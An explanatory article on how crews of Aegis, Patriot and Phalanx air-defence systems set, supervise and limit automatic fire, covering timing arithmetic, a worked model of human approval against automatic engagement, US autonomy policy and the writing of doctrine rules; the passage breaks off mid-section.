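# Operating automated air defence: how crews of Aegis and similar systems set, supervise and limit automatic fire

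## What an automated air-defence system does, and who operates it

An automated air-defence system uses radars, computers and weapons to find an aircraft or missile, track it, calculate how to hit it and shoot at it. People direct that process, though in some settings they only watch and step in when needed. The best-known example is Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. About 90 American ships carried it in 2021, according to Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis missile-defence programme, in a public interview at the think tank CSIS (*Maritime Security Dialogue*). The Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Phalanx gun apply similar principles on a smaller scale.

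Automated air defence grew out of raids too large for people to sort by hand. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces it to the Japanese kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and the fear of atomic bombing that followed. From the late 1950s, the SAGE network (semi-automated ground environment) used computers to combine reports from radars around the edge of the United States and show operators which defences could reach an intruder. The operators then gave the order to engage. In 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller version for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System, but the Navy's missiles still could not cope with many attackers at once. Druggan told CSIS that failed live firings, particularly in the 1960s, helped convince the Navy that it could not protect a carrier from a massed raid of Soviet anti-ship missiles. The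 Navy developed Aegis in response. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the first engineering model of the Aegis radar went aboard a test ship in 1973, and the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983.

### The parts of Aegis and the people who run them

Four parts of Aegis matter most for air defence. The SPY-1 radar, which has flat, fixed antennas, searches the sky, tracks targets and sends course corrections to missiles in flight. The command-and-decision system, made up of the central computer and its consoles, maintains the picture of everything around the ship and manages identification queries, alerts and data links. The weapons control system takes an order to engage and, according to the Navy training text *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, "schedules, controls, and assesses" the engagement. The fourth part is the missiles and the smaller fire-control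 radars, which light up a target so that a missile can home on the reflection.

The crew fights the ship from the combat information center, a compartment of consoles and large shared screens. The captain is responsible for every weapon fired, and the tactical action officer is the captain's deputy for fighting the ship. This officer is responsible for the ship's defence and the safe use of its combat systems, according to *Division Officer Training*, a Navy course sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The captain appoints each tactical action officer in writing and usually grants them the authority to release weapons. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, standing orders gave that authority only to the captain and the tactical action officer, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

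Under these two, an air-warfare coordinator runs the air battle. An identification supervisor works out what each object is, an electronic-warfare supervisor listens for its radar emissions, and a missile system supervisor handles the launch. Most console operators are enlisted specialists. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) assigns operations specialists the upkeep of the center's displays and plots, and its *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Fire Controlman (FC)* (2025) assigns fire controlmen the operation and repair of the radars and missile systems.

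A watch crew can be small. A destroyer has about 300 sailors, but they also hunt submarines, run the engines and cook. The land-based Aegis site in Romania defends only against ballistic missiles. According to Druggan, a rotation there has about 33 people divided into three watch sections, so roughly eleven are on watch at a time.

### One engagement from detection to assessment

The SPY-1 radar detects an unknown object within range without anyone pointing an antenna, because it steers its beams electronically. It can follow more than 100 targets while still searching for others. The crew decides how it searches. On the day of the 1988 shootdown, the crew of Vincennes had the radar on high power across one arc of bearings and low power across the rest, with its sensitivity on automatic.

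The computer then opens a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed, height, course and assigned identity. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how the command-and-decision system merges reports from several sensors into a single track file. A supervisor checks that the tracks are accurate and up to date, and operators can attach short text labels to them. The position on the screen is always slightly old because the target moves while the radar pulse returns and the computer processes it. To aim a missile, the system has to predict where the target will be. Errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam, the missile's flight and the target's motion add up, and engineers set a limit on the total, called an error budget.

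A ship also receives tracks from other ships and aircraft. They share finished tracks over a radio network called Link 16, so a crew can see an object that another unit is following. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares radar measurements detailed enough to aim weapons, so one ship can fire at a target that its own radar cannot see. But the firing ship then takes on the other unit's delays and navigation errors as well as its own, Druggan said.

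The computer helps least with identification. It can send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a working, correctly set transponder answers with a code. On Vincennes it queried the tracks around the ship once a minute. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken, switched off or wrongly set. A civilian code also proves little, because Iranian military aircraft in the Gulf had used every type of code and at times flew along airline routes. The crew therefore combines the reply with other evidence, such as the track's course and height, its radar emissions, airline timetables and any answer to a radio warning. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the 1988 investigation, wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft on its screens, and that this remained "a matter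 for human judgment".

If the track looks hostile, someone has to decide whether to shoot and with what. The weapons control system calculates when a missile could be fired and where it would meet the target. It can also match weapons to targets, which matters in a raid, when a long-range missile fired at one attacker is no longer available for the next. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, says in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that newer versions show operators the probabilities or reasons behind a recommendation. This can help operators judge whether a shot would hit, but whether they should fire at the target depends on its identification.

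Firing has a physical safeguard. In 1988 the captain of Vincennes had to turn a key before the missiles could launch, and Druggan describes a switch that sets the whole system to "firing" or "nonfiring" whatever the level of automation. After launch, the system takes over again. SPY-1 guides a Standard missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon, through the middle of its flight, and a fire-control radar illuminates the target for the final approach. A cruiser has four of these illuminators and a destroyer three, which limits how many such missiles the crew can guide onto targets at once. Newer missiles with their own radar ease that limit.

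Finally, the system assesses whether the target has broken up or is still coming. The crew can then order another shot, choose a shorter-range weapon or cease fire, but any second attempt must fit in the time left after the first.

### Approving a shot and stopping a shot

Most of an Aegis crew's work is supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and stepping in when needed, without performing it by hand. The system plots tracks and calculates intercepts. Operators correct the tracks, and an officer may refuse an intercept.

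Crews can involve a person in the decision to fire in two ways. In the first, the system prepares the shot but does not fire until a person acts. Military writers call this having a person "in the loop". In the second, the system fires unless a person stops it, and the person is "on the loop". According to Work, Aegis and Patriot are among the systems that crews can run in the second way. He adds that crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

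The same officer may sit at the same console whether the system needs approval to fire or fires unless stopped, but hesitation has a different result in each case. If approval is needed, the ship holds its fire, and a real missile may get through. If the officer can only stop the shot, the ship fires, perhaps at an airliner or an ally. Aegis crews can choose either arrangement, with settings that run from fully manual to Auto-Special, in which the system fires at qualifying tracks unless someone intervenes.

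In either arrangement, the classic systems follow written rules and do not learn. People enter the conditions in advance, and the computer applies them in the same way to every track until someone changes them. More recently, Druggan said that engineers had used machine learning to search archived test data and improve the algorithms that pick out the real target in ballistic missile defence. Watermolen reports that it now also helps radar processing to separate possible threats from background noise. Neither describes a learning system that decides what to shoot.

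### Patriot and Phalanx

Patriot is the US Army's mobile system against aircraft and missiles and, like Aegis, dates from the 1980s. A Patriot battery has a ground radar, several truck-drawn launchers and a control van where a few soldiers watch the screens. It has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Friendly aircraft, often many of them, fly in the airspace that Patriot crews defend, which makes a wrong identification especially dangerous.

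Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. It carries its own search and tracking radars on the gun mount and can do everything from detection to firing without the rest of the ship's combat system. Druggan described it as useful against small boats and many, but not all, anti-ship missiles. The gun can be in automatic mode and still be kept from firing. On Vincennes in 1988, the one working Phalanx was in its automatic air-defence mode with "hold fire" switched on.

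### How much time the crew has

The case for automatic fire rests on arithmetic. Radar energy travels in nearly a straight line, as the training text *Antenna Height And Speed* explains, while the sea curves away beneath it. A missile skimming the waves therefore stays hidden until it crosses the radar's horizon. The distance in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. The constant comes from the radius of the earth, which engineers increase by a third in the calculation because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, works an example with an antenna at 30 m and a target at 100 m and gets 63.8 km, which agrees with the shorter formula.

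An antenna 15 m high can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in 84 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds at 900 m/s. The entire engagement sequence and the interceptor's flight must fit within that time.

The 1988 investigation gives a rough idea of what the flight costs. The two missiles from Vincennes met their target about 8 nautical miles (15 km) away, 21 seconds after launch, an average of some 700 m/s. At that speed, an interceptor would meet the incoming missile at these distances from the ship:

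| Delay from detection to launch | Incoming missile at 300 m/s | Incoming missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 km | 11.0 km |
| 10 seconds | 15.5 km | 7.1 km |
| 20 seconds | 13.4 km | 3.1 km |

If the crew thinks for ten seconds, it loses about 2 km against the slower missile and about 4 km against the faster one. If an interceptor launched after that delay misses the faster missile, the ship has about eight seconds left to try again. On Vincennes, 17 seconds passed just between the turn of the captain's key and the launch.

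These distances are estimates. A radar may detect a small missile only after it has crossed the horizon, and certain layers of air can carry the beam further, as RF Cafe's *radar horizon line of sight* notes. A higher antenna helps only a little. At 30 m, the horizon moves out to about 32 km, which adds 22 seconds against the slower missile and 7 against the faster. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 m would have a horizon of about 235 km for the same target, which is why ships benefit so much from networks that share weapon-grade measurements.

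Calabrese told The War Zone that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He speaks for the manufacturer, but the figures support his claim for a fast missile just above the waves, though not for every target. By the same formula, an airliner at 10,000 m comes over the horizon more than 400 km away, and a crew may have many minutes to identify it. The crew loses much of that time when the ship operates close to an airfield, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out in 1988. The aircraft that Vincennes shot down had taken off less than 50 nautical miles away, and by the time the captain learned of it he had under five minutes to decide.

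## Deciding how much to delegate

A crew decides hours or days before any attack how freely its system may fire, based on a forecast of what will be flying nearby and who might attack. It has to decide early because a fast missile flying just above the waves may reach the ship 28 seconds after it appears over the horizon, which leaves no time to choose a mode.

### The settings of Aegis and Patriot

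Aegis and Patriot have nearly the same range of settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two in a study of how people come to rely on automated systems more than the systems' reliability warrants. The table follows that comparison and adds who starts each shot and who can stop it.

| Aegis | Patriot | What the system does | Who starts the shot | Who can stop it |
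|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Shows the track; an operator decides what it is | A person | A person, by withholding the order |
| Identification rules | Automatic identification | Assigns an identity to the track | A person, unless the crew has also enabled automatic fire | A person |
| Auto SM | Semi-automatic mode | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | A person | A person, by withholding the order |
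| Auto-Special | Automatic mode | Fires at tracks that meet set conditions | The system | A person, by halting the engagement |

Crews can automate identification without automating fire. Aegis crews do this with three kinds of rule, which they can switch on separately or together. One sends IFF queries to everything inside a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks from the display when they look like weather or other clutter. An officer still has to order each shot, but the order is a weaker check when the officer has no time to examine why a track is marked "hostile" and so accepts the system's identification by approving the shot.

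*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives more general names for these arrangements. Paul Scharre is an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In his terms, Aegis is semi-autonomous in Auto SM and supervised autonomous in Auto-Special. He calls a system fully autonomous if nobody can watch it and step in.

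In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Scharre rejects the claim, sometimes made, that Aegis proves fully autonomous weapons already exist. He argues that a comparable case would be to set a ship to "full auto-special", turn it towards enemy territory and have everybody get off. He accepts that defensive systems need an automatic mode because threats move so fast, but he describes a mode that a person supervises and can switch off.

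Whether a ship can fire by itself depends on a launcher switch as well as the setting. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. With the key off, the ship will launch nothing, even if a track meets every condition for Auto-Special. A captain could therefore set up automatic fire and keep the key off until a warning arrives, but would then lose the time it takes to turn the key and ready the launchers.

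### What should move the choice

Short warning favours automatic fire. Scharre compares defence against a mass of missiles and rockets to fast chess. Given enough time, a person working with a computer could beat a person or a computer playing alone. But with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, he wrote in 2016, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program has complete information about the board, while an air-defence system may lack something the officer knows, such as the late departure of an airliner. The officer still needs time to apply that knowledge.

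The number of attackers matters because approving each shot separately delays the later ones. Suppose three missiles cross the horizon together at 900 m/s and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. By the estimates in the previous section, the first interceptor meets its target about 7 km from the ship and the second about 3 km away. The officer approves the third shot at 30 seconds, two seconds after the third missile arrives. An officer who can approve several shots with one order avoids this problem, but then examines the tracks as a group.

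Friendly and civil traffic, by contrast, is a reason to delegate less. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a Defense Science Board review that Montgomery quotes, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Even rare identification errors matter in such traffic, as two hypothetical error rates show. If the system had wrongly marked one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones, and only 18% of the tracks it marked as missiles would have been hostile. With one error in 10,000 sorties, the share would have been 69%.

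An identification error rate that is acceptable in an empty ocean may therefore be far too high beside an airport, where there is more traffic. The rate also varies from day to day. Montgomery notes that turbulent air and echoes from a coast can make a radar report objects that do not exist or miss ones that do. The error rate of the SPY-1 radar is classified, so outsiders cannot use the true figure in a calculation like the one above.

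Finally, the crew has to compare the harm of a wrong shot with that of a missed one. The two can be close in lives lost. The airliner that Vincennes shot down carried 290 people, about as many as a destroyer's crew. Other harms depend on the political situation. Montgomery points out that an accidental launch near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea could look like an attack and start a wider conflict. A single mistaken launch adds less to the danger of escalation in open war, though it can still kill friendly pilots.

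Montgomery also uses a fictional scenario to show how restraint can fail and to argue that Navy practice relies too heavily on human reaction time. The destroyer USS Nitze sails past such a reef with its launch key off and an operator's approval required for every shot. Supersonic missiles appear, and when the alarm to man battle stations sounds, the ship has less than five seconds left. The scenario illustrates the danger but is not evidence of how often a crew would face it.

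### A worked comparison

These considerations can be combined in a small calculation. Take only the tracks that meet the conditions for automatic fire, and let

- h be the share of those tracks that are really hostile;
- m be the chance that a person's approval of a correct shot comes too late;
- e be the chance that the operator approves a wrong shot.

Suppose for now that a wrong shot and a missed attacker cost the same. Under automatic fire, the system shoots at every qualifying track. It misses no attacker through delay, but it makes a wrong shot at each track that is not hostile, a share of 1 − h. If a person must approve each shot, the ship fails to engage a share h × m because of delay and wrongly shoots at a share (1 − h) × e. Automatic fire does better when its errors are fewer:

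1 − h < h × m + (1 − h) × e

which simplifies to

(1 − h)(1 − e) < h × m

The left side is the harm that the operator prevents by refusing wrong shots. The right side is the harm that the operator causes by being late. Solving for h gives the share of hostile tracks above which automatic fire is better:

h = (1 − e) / (1 − e + m)

Suppose there are 100 qualifying tracks, 60 of them hostile, and the operator approves a fifth of the wrong shots (e = 0.2). Automatic fire makes 40 errors, all of them wrong shots. The table compares this result with human approval when the crew has more time and when it has very little.

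| Chance that approval is too late (m) | Errors with automatic fire | Errors with human approval | Automatic fire is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 wrong shots | 18 missed attackers and 8 wrong shots, 26 in all | h = 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 40 wrong shots | 54 missed attackers and 8 wrong shots, 62 in all | h = 0.47 |

With 60% hostile tracks, the crew should keep approval for itself at m = 0.3 and delegate it to the system at m = 0.9. With the earlier traffic figures, the same calculation at m = 0.9 gives 0.69 for a system with one false target in 10,000 sorties, which is above the threshold of 0.47, and 0.18 for a system with one in 1,000, which is far below it. The break-even rate is about one false target in 4,000 sorties.

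The operator's skill matters as much as the time available. If e = 1, the operator approves every wrong shot, so the left side of the inequality falls to zero and the operator adds only delay. Automatic fire then does better whenever that delay is likely to let an attacker through. A crew that wants human approval to protect airliners has to make sure that its officers do refuse some shots.

The threshold changes greatly when one error is much worse than the other. If a wrong shot is k times as bad as a missed attacker, the left side becomes k(1 − h)(1 − e). With e = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the threshold is 0.47 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.90 if a wrong shot is ten times as bad, and 0.08 if a missed attacker is ten times as bad. Two captains could agree on every probability and still choose different modes because they disagree about k.

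The model leaves out several things, including a supervisor's power to stop an automatic shot. If a supervisor stops half the wrong shots in time and never stops a correct one, the threshold at m = 0.3 falls from 0.73 to 0.50, which makes automatic fire more attractive. But a supervisor needs time to notice and react. When an attack is so fast that nine in ten approvals come too late, most vetoes will probably come too late as well.

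The model also does not allow for an operator who refuses to fire at a real attacker. Such refusals would raise the number of missed attackers and favour automatic fire. The model treats the quantities as known and independent, but in practice bad sensor data can lower h and raise e together, because the operator sees the same misleading track as the computer.

The model's largest omission is that errors can repeat. Scharre calls the harm that a system could do before a person corrects it its "damage potential", which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. If a faulty rule makes the system fire at a new track every five seconds and the crew needs 20 seconds to recognise the fault, four wrong engagements may begin before anyone stops it. An operator who approves shots one by one has a chance to halt after the first. The model counts only average errors, so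 it doesn't distinguish many separate mistakes from one mistake that the system repeats. It also assumes that every interceptor hits and that the magazine never runs low.

### How the Navy and the Army chose

Kahn and colleagues argue that the services ran these similar machines differently, with the Navy organising itself around human decisions and the Army around the system's decisions.

As evidence for the Navy, Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and that they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told officers to seek other evidence. For the Army, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2002 field manual that made automatic engagement Patriot's default and gave the short time available against ballistic missiles as a reason. They also cite criticism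 that Army training relied on rote drills and gave too little practice in judgement.

Montgomery, describing the practice from inside the Navy, writes that it does not run Aegis without a person in the process. The Navy deliberately requires a person to act before the system fires, through both the rules that crews enter and the keyed switch. She reports two reasons from interviews with combat-system operators. They regarded the decision to kill as part of command, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire under supervision alone. They were unsure how its rules would interact and knew that the radar could be wrong.

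The contrast is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin and mostly old. Kahn and colleagues base their description of the Aegis modes on a 2003 thesis and the 1991 manual, and their description of the Patriot modes on a 1987 field manual. Because a manual records what a service taught, it cannot show how often captains switched on Auto-Special, or whether they still follow the same habits with newer software and faster threats. Montgomery's paper is more recent, but her footnote for the interviews names only one officer, who had taught air defence at the Navy's surface warfare school and served on an Aegis destroyer. She cites Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) for the keyed switch, so their accounts are not fully independent.

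The 1991 manual is also ambiguous evidence, because a preference for human decisions does not necessarily imply caution. The manual expresses distrust of the equipment, but also states that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This leaves the decision with a person but still resolves doubt in favour of firing.

The sources disagree about which mode Army crews were using when Patriot hit friendly aircraft in 2003. Montgomery describes crews who let the system act and could intervene. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop for both fatal engagements, and Kahn and colleagues state that in some of the incidents an operator confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. If operators did approve the shots, the automatic default cannot fully explain what happened. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators had learned from doctrine, training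 and earlier success to trust the system without question. In the model's terms, the Army had an approval step with e close to 1.

The missions also differed. Montgomery observes that a Patriot crew in 2003 defended a fixed place against a known, limited type of threat, while a warship must watch every direction for many types. She adds that Patriot's operators were often junior and had limited experience. A difference in mission could lead the services to choose different modes even if they trusted machines equally. The Army's practice also changed. After the third incident, Patriot operators received instructions not to use the fully automatic modes, and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The documents therefore support a difference in stated practice up to about 2003. Both services had disasters, and the documents do not establish that either approach is safer.

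### Who may switch automatic fire on

A Navy captain can delegate the authority to fire, but according to Montgomery, officers expect the captain to decide whether to use lethal force. So the captain should also decide whether to enable Auto-Special, since enabling it amounts to a single advance order to shoot at every track that meets the conditions.

The captain acts within rules of engagement, the orders from higher command on when force is permitted. These can favour restraint for years. Montgomery, who served aboard an aircraft carrier in the region, recalls that the naval rules in and around the Gulf from 2008 to 2011 were called "disciplined restraint". Patriot crews work under similar layers of orders, including airspace control orders and weapon control status, which sets how freely they may fire. Higher commanders can also take the choice away from the crew, as they did in 2003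 with the instruction to stop using automatic modes.

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces the directive and comments on its changes.

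The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A system with an autonomous mode counts as autonomous even if its crew usually approves shots by hand, and Scharre names Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems with such modes. But the directive exempts a supervised defensive weapon from this senior review if it meets these conditions:

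- an operator supervises it;
- it selects and engages "materiel targets", which means equipment such as aircraft and missiles and excludes people as targets;
- it provides local defence against an attack that is "time-critical", or a "saturation" attack with too many weapons for people to handle one by one;
- it protects an installation with personnel or a vehicle or vessel with people on board.

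The two kinds of attack correspond to warning time and number of attackers, the first two considerations in choosing a mode. None of the conditions concerns friendly traffic. An aircraft counts as materiel even though people may be inside it, so the exemption gives an airliner no special protection against misidentification. That protection has to come from testing, the rules the crew enters and the commander's judgement at the time.

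A separate exemption, added in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels and vehicles. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without the special approval that the 2012 version of the directive would have required. This exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Nobody aboard could turn a key or cut the power, so supervision would depend on the communications link.

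Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The services must establish training and procedures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate it must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Acquisition officials must also record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

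*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered national security agencies in early June 2026 to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report published by Formosa Deportiva. That period ended in early September, but no reissued directive was publicly known by early October, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

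Bloomberg also reported that in April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the report, says the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Air-defence crews have had that arrangement since the 1980s, though with fixed rules and against incoming attackers, whereas the new doctrine covers targeting in general, including attack. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Read literally, that does not describe Auto-Special, but the official may not have meant rule-based defences. Whether the statement covers them depends on how AI is defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions because there is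 no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft defence bill on 10 June that would make the directive's review process law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. Another provision would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the numbers that a commander now has to guess, including how often operators approve a wrong shot.

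*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Aegis only partly fits that argument, because its crews can change the mode and rewrite the rules at sea. But they can choose only among settings that engineers built, and they can stop a shot only if the display shows them the problem in time.

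## Writing the rules the system will follow

The rules that an Aegis crew can rewrite at sea are called doctrine statements. Each one pairs a set of conditions with an action, such as sending an IFF query or launching a missile, and the system takes that action for every track that meets the conditions. The crew uses these statements to set out the captain's intentions before a fight. To do this, they have to express in numbers a judgement that an officer would otherwise make about one aircraft at a time.

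The Navy also uses the word "doctrine" for instructions to people. *FIGHTING DOCTRINE (Notebook)*, a set of Navy course notes, uses it for all the publications on how to fight a ship. Air-defence doctrine in this sense includes the distances at which someone should question an approaching aircraft by radio and then warn it off. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, give 30 and 20 nautical miles as sample settings. A person following such an instruction can hold back if something looks wrong, but the computer applies a doctrine statement exactly as the crew entered it.

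### The five kinds of statement

Calfee's master's thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), gives the fullest public description. Calfee, then a Navy lieutenant, interviewed air-defence instructors and built a computer simulation of a cruiser's watch team. Kahn and colleagues took their description of the Aegis modes from this thesis.

| Statement | Conditions described publicly | What the system does |
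|---|---|---|
| IFF | Range and bearing from the ship | Sends an IFF query |
| Identification | Height, speed, course, location, IFF reply | Assigns an identity |
| Drop-track | Signs that the track is clutter, such as weather | Removes the track from the displays |
| Auto SM | Signs of an imminent threat | Prepares a missile and waits for a person to fire |
| Auto-Special | Signs of an imminent threat | Fires unless a person stops it |

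Besides raising an alarm, Auto SM can, by Calfee's account, ready the missile system until only the Fire button is left to press. Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special as a defence against a fast anti-ship missile that the ship detects very close in. Crews typically use identification statements for the more routine task of picking out airliners by their predictable speeds and heights.

The statements can work in sequence. An IFF statement queries the tracks in an area, an identification statement uses the replies to assign identities, and a weapons statement may then use those identities to select targets. Public descriptions don't show how often crews write weapons statements that depend on assigned identities. Calfee writes that the weapons statements look for "a hostile, imminent, and dangerous threat", which could refer to an assigned identity, a flight profile or both. The thresholds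 that crews enter are not public, and Calfee used simplified models of the radar and IFF equipment because the real ones are classified.

### Who drafts, checks and approves

According to Calfee, the watch team sets the conditions and enters them in advance. Of the 11 members of the simulated team, only the combat systems coordinator, who monitors and repairs the equipment, is listed as skilled in using Aegis doctrine. This suggests that one specialist enters the rules while others decide what those rules should achieve, although a real ship may divide the work differently.

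Whoever drafts a doctrine statement needs to know what the equipment can and cannot do. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires one volume to supply this information to the people who develop a ship's doctrine, covering manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. The manuals must also explain the "doctrine management function", through which people enter rules by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. *BATTLE ORDERS*, a set of Navy course slides, warns captains that a manual for a whole class of ships may not be accurate for each one. It advises them to cover their own ship's peculiarities in their battle orders, the captain's written instructions to the watch.

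Battle orders are also the closest thing to an approval step in these documents. The slides advise captains to use them to set how freely the tactical action officer may release weapons, and suggest including engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. A doctrine statement should apply those criteria. The public documents are much less clear about who checks that it does and who may switch on an individual statement.

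If the captain decides when to enable Auto-Special, the captain should also control any identification statement that a weapons statement depends on. Otherwise, a supervisor who adjusts an identification statement to tidy up the display could change what the ship fires at without changing the weapons statement.

### One rule and four objects

Choosing the conditions is hard, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a crew wants automatic fire against missiles flying just above the sea. A strict rule would select any track that is inbound, has given no friendly IFF reply, flies faster than 250 m/s and is below 100 m.

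Four objects approach the ship: a sea-skimming missile, a slow drone, a fighter about to land on a nearby carrier and an airliner climbing away from an airport. The strict rule selects only the missile. It misses the drone because the drone flies at a fifth of the required speed and its height, exactly 100 m, is not below the limit. The crew therefore lowers the minimum speed to 45 m/s and raises the height limit to 300 m.

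| Object | Strict rule: above 250 m/s, below 100 m | Loose rule: above 45 m/s, below 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, 300 m/s at 10 m | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Drone, 50 m/s at 100 m | Too slow and not low enough | Qualifies |
| Landing fighter, 70 m/s at 200 m | Too slow, too high and has a friendly IFF reply | Only the IFF reply keeps it out |
| Climbing airliner, 180 m/s at 3,000 m | Too slow and too high | Only its height keeps it out |

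The loose rule covers the drone, but it relies entirely on the IFF reply to protect the fighter. If the transponder fails, or the ship does not receive the reply, the fighter qualifies for automatic fire, which it would not under the strict rule.

Suppose that the carrier lands 60 aircraft a day and that the ship fails to get a reply from one in 100. Under the loose rule, about four friendly aircraft a week would qualify. Under the strict rule, the radar would also have to show the fighter at more than three times its real speed and less than half its real height. If the speed and height errors each occurred once in 1,000 landings, and all three failures were independent, they would coincide with a missing reply once in 100 million landings. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because one fault can cause several errors. For example, if the system confused the fighter's track with a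 missile's, both speed and height would be wrong.

The airliner loses protection too. Its IFF reply doesn't protect it because the reply is a civil code, and in Calfee's list of IFF modes, only the encrypted Mode 4 separates friendly military aircraft from everyone else. The airliner's height protects it in the example, but wouldn't close to an airport. On a normal three-degree approach, an airliner is below 300 m for about the last 5.7 km before the runway, and it would meet the rule's conditions if the ship lay ahead of it.

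The loose rule also misses some of these drones. Radar tracks movement over the surface, so a drone that flies at 50 m/s through the air into a 10 m/s headwind approaches at only 40 m/s, which is below the rule's limit. The crew could lower the limit again, but the speed condition would then exclude hardly any aircraft.

A better solution is to write two statements, one with the strict conditions for Auto-Special and one with the loose conditions for Auto SM, so that an officer decides whether to engage slow tracks. The officer has time to do this because the drone is much slower than the missile. By the horizon formula, a radar 15 m above the sea could see an object flying at 100 m from about 57 km away, a distance the drone covers in 19 minutes. Even if the radar detects the drone only at 10 km, the crew has more than three minutes. With dozens of drones, the officer would again run short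 of time.

The crew could also exclude the airspace through which the carrier's aircraft return. That would protect a fighter with a dead transponder, but it would also leave a corridor through which an attacker could fly to the carrier.

Another option is to require three missed IFF replies in a row. If replies go missing at random one time in 100, three in a row will go missing one time in a million, but a broken transponder never replies. The extra queries also take time. On Vincennes the system sent one a minute, so the third would come two minutes after the first. By the horizon formula, the missile in the example, flying at 10 m, would reach the ship sooner than that, about 97 seconds after the same radar could first detect it.

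### How one rule affects another

The problems grow when the crew splits the work between statements. Suppose an identification statement marks every low, inbound track without a friendly reply as hostile, and an Auto-Special statement fires at hostile tracks within 20 km. The second statement adds only a distance check, so it doesn't recheck whether a returning fighter is friendly. If the fighter's reply goes missing one time in 100, the system marks it hostile one time in 100 and fires just as often once it comes within range. Even if the reply returns before then, the system will still fire unless it or an operator corrects the identity.

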